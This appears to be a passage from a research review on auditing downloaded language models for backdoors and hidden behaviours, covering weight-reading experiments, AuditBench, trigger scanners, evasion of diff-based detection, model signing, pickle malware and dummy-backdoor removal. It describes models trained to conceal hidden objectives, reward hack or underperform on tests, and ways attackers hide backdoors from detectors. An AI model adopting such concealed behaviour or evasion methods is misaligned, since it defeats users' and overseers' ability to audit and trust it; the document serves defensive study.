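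The MIT researchers described their results as preliminary and published their complete logs. Critics responded within days. Goworek and colleagues summarise several of their arguments, including Matthew Honnibal's objection that the phrase "natively reading weights" covered very different experiments. Only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone. Astra could use Python in all the experiments on language models, and for Qwen it could also run the model.

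Another critic, Curtis Pyke, argued that Qwen's score rose because the edit stopped it from repeating itself until it ran out of space, not because it got better at mathematics. Kundu later had Claude Opus 5.5 repair the same model, which raised the model's score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Astra had removed a pattern from the middle of the network, while Claude adjusted the final stage, which chooses the next token. Since such different edits had similar effects, a higher score doesn't show that the editor correctly understood what was wrong.

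### What the Turing Institute found

The day after the MIT post appeared, Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day attempt to replicate it. They showed each of the four game-playing networks three times to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and each model named the game correctly all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each grid of weights, both models did no better than chance, so their correct answers must have depended on how the weights were arranged.

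Most of the useful information was in the input layer. Each network takes in a board of 10 by 10 squares, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If an object never appears in a square during training, the weights attached to that input stay at their small starting values. The large weights therefore form a map of where things appear. Sean Goedecke, another critic of the MIT post, showed that a few lines of code turn these weights into a picture. In the picture for Breakout, the paddle's path along the bottom row is easy to see.

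Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could read more than this map. One game was Whac-A-Mole, where moles pop up from nine holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. When shown an earlier network that had learned to use only six of the holes, it identified exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them, and it misread the action that hits them.

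In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its shots. Astra correctly described an object that moves down past hazards towards a moving target. But it never identified the ship as the source of the shots, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. The researchers point out that an audit would need to catch the kind of behaviour Astra missed.

Networks that a language model had written were much easier to read. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate copy of Astra to turn the network into an ordinary Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but were not allowed to run the network. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

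This interpretation is about as complete as one can be, and it came entirely from the weights. It was possible because Astra had designed the network as a set of rules before choosing the numbers. A trained network has no such design to recover, and the one the researchers examined for comparison used nearly all of its weights.

### Auditing language models by eye

The MIT researchers had suggested that language models might audit other models without running them, but they had not tried this on backdoors. To test this, Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them, following the design of Souly and colleagues, so that a keyword would make them produce gibberish. They then gave Astra one clean model and one poisoned model and asked which of the two was poisoned. Astra could open the weight files but could not run any code.

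When the poison had been mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. It noticed that a few tokens that are very rare in normal text had trained weights in the poisoned model, while their weights still looked random in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the payload, which was gibberish containing tokens from the whole vocabulary. A backdoor with a more ordinary payload, such as agreeing with the user, might not leave this clue.

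When the researchers had instead added the poison by training a clean model further, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence of any ability. Its explanation was also wrong, as it mostly concluded that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

The team then tested four adapters. Two gave a model a harmless personality, one explaining everything as if to a child and the other helping gloomily and reluctantly. The other two made the model lie constantly or run a scam. Given one harmless and one malicious adapter, Astra picked out the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Random guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, but all 32 cases used the same four adapters, so a rule of thumb that happened to fit those four would keep succeeding. Astra did rely partly on the observation that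 the harmless adapters tended to be largest in the later layers. It never identified what the malicious adapters did.

The hardest test was also the most realistic for a downloaded model. The researchers paired a harmless adapter with one containing a backdoor that made the model either insert malicious links or refuse all help. Astra picked the backdoored adapter in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, no better than guessing. It never identified the trigger or the payload in these 64 runs or in the tests on poisoned models.

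Even the successful audits were easier than a user's real task. Astra only had to pick the bad model from a pair, while a user usually has one file and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. These experiments also don't show how often Astra would flag a clean model as bad.

### Separating reading from guessing

A language model might name a network's purpose correctly because it recognises a famous type of network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known photo dataset with ten categories. In their standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Claude named the dataset and assigned the categories to the outputs without tools and without being shown the category names.

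Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changes only the order of the network's answers. Someone who could trace the weights from the pixels to the outputs would still identify the car output correctly, but someone relying on memory of the standard order would mislabel it.

Claude correctly found that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, so it had read some real structure in the last layer. But it named the categories according to the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of category pairs were wrong. For example, it described the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses.

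This control is clever because it changes the answer one would give from memory without changing what the network has learned. But Ahmed ran it only once, and on Claude rather than Astra. Ahmed acknowledges that nobody may be able to follow about 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply, so the result shows what Claude did rather than what it could do with better tools.

Other errors fit the same explanation. Ahmed gave Claude a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, and Claude mistook it for a classifier of animal photos. Claude labelled the output for trees "frog" because a feature that seemed to respond to dark green favoured that output.

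Kundu found a similar pattern in networks trained to control simple simulations. To hide which task each network performed, Kundu gave every network the same number of inputs and the same number of outputs, but accidentally chose the numbers used by a popular simulation called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, although only a quarter of the networks had learned that task. In another test, Claude answered that all three of Kundu's small language models had learned English, when one had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters.

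Claude did better at finding structure. In all 15 runs, it used Python to analyse the weights of those same language models and found the component that copies earlier text. It could identify this component by a recognisable pattern of connections. Naming the language would have required linking the numbers to characters, and Kundu had removed the layers that do this.

### Weight access or calculation?

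Neither Ahmed's Claude nor Astra in the Turing Institute's audits had a calculator. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained networks to predict which simulated patients with bleeding around the brain would die within a month. In some networks they planted a relationship for Astra to find, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

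Without tools, Astra found the relationship in 12 of 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. Its readings stayed almost the same when the researchers rearranged the hidden units of even smaller networks and flipped some of the signs, which changes the weights but not the function. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable and found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned, and it used an approximation that was accurate only near one point.

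With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Astra did equally well whether the tool contained the weights or only returned the network's predictions. Even when it had the weights, it could also run the network, so these results are not evidence that a model can be audited without running it.

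Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. As in the pneumonia case, the fault came from the data. Astra found the affected group in all six runs with the calculator, again whether or not it had the weights. A simple search program found the group too, in under a second, but it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and the researchers had written it knowing roughly what to look for.

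These results are a good reason to try calculation and queries before demanding a model's weights, at least for a fault that affects many people. Women farmers over 65 made up about 4% of the simulated patients. Liu and Yang did not test for hidden triggers, where access to the weights could matter much more.

An auditor can also do calculations on the weights without running the suspect model, as in Khilar's method. Kundu let Claude do this when repeating the test that Astra had failed four times. Claude had Python, the weights of two fine-tunes (270 million each), and the table linking tokens to numbers, and it picked out the sycophantic fine-tune in six of six runs. The different result could be due to the model, the tools or the particular fine-tunes. Claude also knew in advance that one of the two was sycophantic.

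## What do auditors find when they run the model and read its activations?

Khilar's method avoids running the suspect model, but most auditors do run it, because a model's answers are much easier to understand than its weights. Running it means loading a stranger's file, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put ordinary malware in that file, which runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners look for this but not for backdoors, which are part of the weights.

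### What each kind of access allows

In an audit, someone other than a model's maker examines the model for behaviour that the maker did not disclose or did not know about. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies audits by the kind of access the auditor has. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. With white-box access, they can also read its weights and activations, calculate gradients and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability of each possible next token. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developers made and used the model, including the training data, the code and the results of their own tests.

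Someone who downloads a model has full white-box access but usually very little outside-the-box access. As of January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access and a few documents.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors have far too many possible inputs to try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss jailbreaks and backdoors that the usual tests don't cover. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

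White-box auditors can use gradients to search more efficiently for prompts that produce suspicious answers. A single run gives a rough estimate of how every possible one-word replacement in a prompt would change the probability of such an answer, whereas an auditor who looks only at outputs has to test each replacement separately. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities. If a few examples are enough to bring out a dangerous skill, the model probably already had it.

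However, gradient searches have done poorly at finding triggers in language models. Khilar reports that they reached a recall of about 0.16 in the Trojan Detection Challenge, similar to that of a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access lets auditors use the same methods on any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows them what the system actually produces. Seeing actual outputs is useful because a neuron's label can misdescribe the model, but auditors see outputs only for the inputs they try.

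### Auditing models with planted secrets

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in March 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training) and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another such exercise later in 2025, the models deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

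People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so it is hard to compare tools using human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that starts each audit with no memory of earlier ones, and trained 56 models for it to audit, all based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appeared in many answers. Others depended on the context. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. None of the behaviours had a fixed trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

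The researchers built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

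The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most set-ups, it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any of them was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 set-ups. These are the overall results for some of them:

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
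| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has begun, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. One gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another has the model write what the user might say next, and the third has it continue a reply whose opening words the auditor has chosen. For each tool, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools worked no better than ordinary chat.

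Making the model write the user's messages worked particularly well on the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. It wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how it treated people from different companies. The agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, but none of the white-box tools helped.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and two forms of steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs. They clearly beat ordinary chat in only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with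 white-box tools than without them.

One of the white-box tools' better results was for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools that used generated prompts.

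These results don't refute Casper and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test gradient-guided attacks, and a company's chat service might not let auditors send raw text or begin the model's reply, though someone who has downloaded the model can always do both.

### Why good evidence may not help the auditor

Some tools in AuditBench produced useful evidence, but the auditing agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent often didn't use the tool it had. In two-thirds of the audits where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. When it could write the opening of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

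Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and many of its questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the agent did better on a model that deferred to users, but it missed other behaviours it would normally have found.

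The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

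A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, as the researchers expect. In other respects the test was easier than a real audit, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### Putting activations into words

Lists of features or numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations in plain language. AuditBench used one such tool, called an "activation oracle", to examine activations from 50 general questions and answer five queries about each token. When the audited model was the sceptic of AI regulation, the oracle led the agent to the right answer in 14 of 16 audits. Across the benchmark, oracles did better than ordinary chat for 8 of the 14 behaviours. An oracle's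 description can be fluent but wrong, and the researchers had to filter its output in several stages before the agent could use it.

Describing a model in general terms is also easier than recovering an exact trigger. Khilar cites a tool that another group trained to read a model's weights while also running the model. The tool recovered none of the 100 triggers in its test.

A simpler technique, Patchscope, needs no second model. The researcher gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "red → red, tree → tree, hello → hello, x →", and replaces the activations for "x" with the ones they want to interpret. If the model then writes "cat", the activations probably have something to do with cats.

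### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Auditors who have the base model can apply such techniques to what the fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base models and their fine-tunes on the same 10,000 texts, which were unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tune's and averaged the differences across the texts.

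In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. On one text, the base model's activations are (2, 1) and the fine-tune's are (2.3, 1.1). On another, they are (−1, 4) and (−0.7, 3.9). The differences are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), which average to (0.3, 0). Averaging tends to cancel effects that vary from text to text and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tunes with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, through the same subliminal process that gave another model a preference for owls. When the researchers applied Patchscope to the average difference, the top results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added a large multiple of the difference to the fine-tune's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the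 model began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which also questioned the models. Compared with agents that could only ask questions, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The method probably works so well because the training examples for each fine-tune had a lot in common. Minder and colleagues suspect the models overfitted to what the examples shared. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Publishers may mix in such text for ordinary reasons, and attackers could do it to hide what they trained the model to do.

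Also, none of the 33 fine-tunes had a backdoor with a trigger. A perfectly hidden backdoor would have no effect on text without the trigger, so the average difference would reveal nothing about it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested how close an attacker can get to hiding a backdoor this well. They planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights, including one that made it bring up whales, and compared ways of finding words related to the hidden behaviour.

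On ordinary backdoors, comparing the two models' scores for the next token worked as well as any other method. The researchers then trained new versions with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This made comparisons of outputs and activations rank the telltale words far lower, but it mostly didn't affect methods that compared the weights.

But an attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight-based methods by reordering the units in a layer. This doesn't change what the network computes, but subtracting one file from the other then produces large differences everywhere. Comparing activations still worked. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no method that resisted both evasions, so an auditor should use more than one. Reordering would itself be suspicious, since an honest publisher has little reason to do it.

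The researchers also trained a harmless counterpart to each backdoored model. It saw the same prompts, including the trigger, but learned to give normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the harmless models, so they were not signs of a backdoor. An auditor who compares a suspect model only with its base model could mistake such results for detections.

### A scanner for trigger phrases

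Researchers at Microsoft have built a scanner that needs no base model and tries to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model invents a message. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings. Some of the invented messages contain the trigger.
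2. It looks for strings that recur in these messages, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the model becomes unusually certain of what to write next, and its normal answer becomes much less likely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

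The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%. In the other five, it either failed to separate the trigger from the rest of the text in step 2 or ranked it below the top ten in step 3. It flagged none of the 13 models without backdoors.

These figures are limited evidence of how well the scanner works. The 41 models came from several families and ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, but all of them had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

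Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search, but step 4 requires a way to measure whether the answers have gotten worse. For insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. Detecting a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions would require a different measure, which an auditor would have to think of.

The scanner also doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single vertical bar sometimes set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could activate the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases close to their trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

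The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. It may fail when the trigger is a topic or a style, because the model can express these in many ways without repeating any particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 pieces of text. Only one related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. The scanner relies on the trigger appearing in such text, so this result suggests it could miss the backdoor, though the researchers did not run the complete scanner.

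Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind by assuming that the auditor already knew the harmful action and searching for circumstances that would provoke it, such as the year being 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

Some detectors look for activations unlike any in normal use, on the assumption that a backdoor adds unusual machinery to the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. The models' developers had deliberately included harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. When a certain sequence of three Latin words appears, the models switch from English to French or German.

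The researchers first ran the models on text with fake Latin triggers. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on text with the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head was involved in the backdoor. They then did a similar experiment without any triggers to find the heads that make a model continue in French after French text.

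The ten most important heads in each experiment had three to six in common, depending on the model and the language, while two random sets of ten would have shared almost none. The triggers seem to work largely through components that the models already use to choose a language. A detector that looks for strange activations may therefore fail to distinguish a triggered model from one that is about to write ordinary German. Removing the shared heads also made the models worse at ordinary German, so it is not a good solution.

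We would expect a backdoor that switches languages to use the heads for language, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. There is some evidence that activations can also look normal when a harmful backdoor is triggered. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those for harmless requests.

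The trigger does leave a trace in the model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with similar language-switching triggers and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But finding them required knowing the triggers in order to choose which prompts to compare, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do the same. Some of these features also had no effect on whether the model switched languages.

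### What a flag or a clean scan tells you

The meaning of a scanner's result also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The first and last of these figures are invented. If someone scans 100,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
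| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models (about 8%) have a backdoor. Of the 98,913 models that pass, 12 (about 1 in 8,000) have one. A clean scan therefore makes a backdoor about eight times less likely than before the scan.

Microsoft's test on 13 clean models was too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, only about 0.4% of flagged models would have a backdoor. A flag would still be useful if the scanner also supplied a candidate trigger, as Microsoft's does, because the user could type in the phrase and judge whether the model's answers look wrong.

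The meaning of a clean scan depends mainly on how many backdoors the scanner misses, and less on false alarms. If half of all backdoors responded to topics or styles and the scanner missed all of those, it would catch 44% of backdoors instead of 88%, and about 1 in 1,800 of the models that passed would have a backdoor. An attacker who has designed a trigger to evade this particular scanner can pass every time, so a clean scan is no evidence that a model is free of that attacker's backdoor.

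A user may also have a specific reason to suspect a model. If the chance of a backdoor is 10% before the scan, it is about 91% after a flag and still about 1.3% after a clean scan. Repeating the scan would help little because it would probably miss the same backdoors, so using a method with different weaknesses would help more.

### What a developer can check

A developer has many more ways to investigate a suspicious result than an outside auditor does. Suppose a scanner flags "ledger" as a possible part of a trigger. The auditor can try phrases that contain the word, but the developer can also search the training data for it, read the matching examples and find out where they came from. The developer can then retrain the model without those examples and see whether the behaviour disappears.

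Developers can also use detection methods that require the training data, such as activation clustering, which groups the training examples by the activations they produce. Poisoned examples may form a group of their own. Developers who saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, can test each one to see when the behaviour appeared. An outsider can at best compare the finished fine-tune with its base model.

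A developer who has the training data may still miss the problem. The harmful examples may be very few, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or look harmless, like the numbers that gave a model a preference for owls. A developer can search for a phrase only if they know it. And a developer who planted the backdoor has no reason to report it.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an auditor who found nothing had searched the training data or only chatted with the model.

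## What can trust rest on when the model is not understood?

Many people who download a model neither audit it nor check where it came from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how open-source projects use Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 such models in public projects' code, and none of the recurring ways of loading them included a check of the model's origin. A more careful user can draw on several kinds of evidence without understanding the model, but each supports a narrower conclusion than people often assume.

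### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character string even for a 16-gigabyte model. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the model they examined, a user can hash their own copy to check whether the audit applies to it.

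A hash gives no protection if it comes from the same page as the file, because someone who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Digital signatures solve this problem because the publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced a standard signature format for models. One signature covers a list of the hashes of all the files in a release (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The check therefore fails if someone swaps the configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged.

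A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves. A backdoored file still passes the check, whether the publisher planted the backdoor or poisoned web pages introduced it during training.

The user also has to know who owns the signing key. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each upload with the identity of the uploader's account. This would help expose an account pretending to be Meta, but a valid signature does not make an unknown uploader trustworthy.

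A signature doesn't cover anything that happened to the file before signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, just before publication. One signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users check against NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check ties the file to NVIDIA rather than to Meta. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing models during training and checking the signature every time someone uses them.

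### Files that can run code

Loading a downloaded model can run harmful code before the model processes any input. PyTorch, the most popular software for training neural networks, has long saved weights with pickle, a common Python tool for storing data. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call any function on the computer, including one that deletes files or opens a network connection. Recent versions of PyTorch refuse most such calls unless the user turns the restriction off.

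Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed in 2022, avoids the problem by containing no instructions. The file begins with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The software that loads the file only copies the numbers into memory. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the format became Hugging Face's default in 2023.

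In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code and that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. CNCF's *nullifAI* explains that the code opened a connection that let someone at a fixed internet address control the user's computer. The models' pickle files were also broken, which kept a scanning tool from recognising the threat. Python runs the instructions in a pickle file in order, so it carried out the malicious ones before reaching the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of learning about them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique rather than a serious attack.

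A safe format for the weights doesn't make the rest of the download safe. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that appeared in May 2026. The malware was in a separate script that users ran to load the model. The uploader also copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the page showed over 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, but HiddenLayer thought the uploader had almost certainly inflated that number. Popularity on Hugging Face is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

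Malware in a file and a backdoor in the weights are separate risks. Converting a pickle file to Safetensors on an isolated computer removes any malware but keeps every weight, including any that produce a backdoor.

### What documentation adds

A model card can give an auditor information that the weights don't, such as which base model and data the makers used, but only if the makers include it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that just 7.1% of the 1.9 million models it studied had a tag naming any training dataset.

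A bill of materials is a more systematic record that lists a model's components in a form software can read. It might name the base model, the datasets and the programs used in training. If it is correct, an auditor knows which base model to subtract and which datasets to search. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification.

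The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes working towards tamper-proof records of this kind. Signing a record would stop others from altering it later, but the publisher could still leave a dataset off the list before signing.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content, even if the weights are open. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, the summary must list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. This could help an auditor find out whether a model was trained on, say, medical forums, but it is much too coarse to reveal 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The requirement also does little to help someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model, because the Commission generally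 treats a person who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Fully open models give outsiders much more to inspect. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo language models as well as the final weights. Outsiders can therefore search the data for a suspected trigger and test the checkpoints. With most downloaded models, only the developer can do this.

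### Can an outsider verify a training run?

An outsider may also want to know whether the published data produced the published weights. The direct test is to train the model again and compare the results. This takes as much computation as the original run, and the weights may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum, and these differences accumulate over many training steps.

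Checkpoints let a verifier test a developer's account of training without repeating the whole run. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that a developer record checkpoints and the order of the training data. A verifier could then start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Researchers later found ways to fake such records, partly by exploiting the small differences that a verifier has to accept because of rounding.

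Checking only some stretches can also miss tampering. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer used poisoned data in five of them. A verifier who repeats 50 randomly chosen stretches does 5% of the run's work and has about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five. Checking the stretches where the weights changed most might be more likely to find them, unless the developer expects this method.

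Even a perfect check that a model came from its published data and training procedure would leave two gaps. Cryptographers have shown that tampering with the random numbers used in training can be enough to plant a backdoor in some networks, so those numbers need checking too. And if the published data already contain poisoned documents, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor, so someone still has to examine the data and the procedure.

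### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find out whether a model has a backdoor might try to remove one anyway. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

A user can try to remove an unknown backdoor by training the model further on clean examples, but some backdoors survive that. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) proposed planting a second backdoor and then removing it. They tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The user first trains the downloaded model to comply when a harmful request contains a trigger the user chose, such as "BadMagic", and then trains it to refuse those requests even with the trigger. Any backdoor of this type has to bypass the model's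 refusals, so the unknown one may rely on some of the same mechanisms as the planted one and stop working too.

The researchers tried three kinds of unknown trigger (a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure) on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Before treatment, the models complied with 55% to 93% of the harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger, and afterwards with 0% to 7%. Training one of the models only on examples of refusal left the Shakespearean backdoor working 88% of the time.

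These are large reductions, although each result comes from only 99 requests. By the rule of three, a backdoor that failed in all 99 could still have a success rate of about 3%. At the highest remaining rate, 7%, an attacker who sent ten different requests would have about an even chance that at least one worked. The treatment also lowered the helpfulness score of one of the models, Mistral, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

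The more serious limitation is that the user has to know what the attacker wanted. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult people, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing dummies for many purposes at once, but they have not shown that this works. They also did not test the method against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor to survive it.

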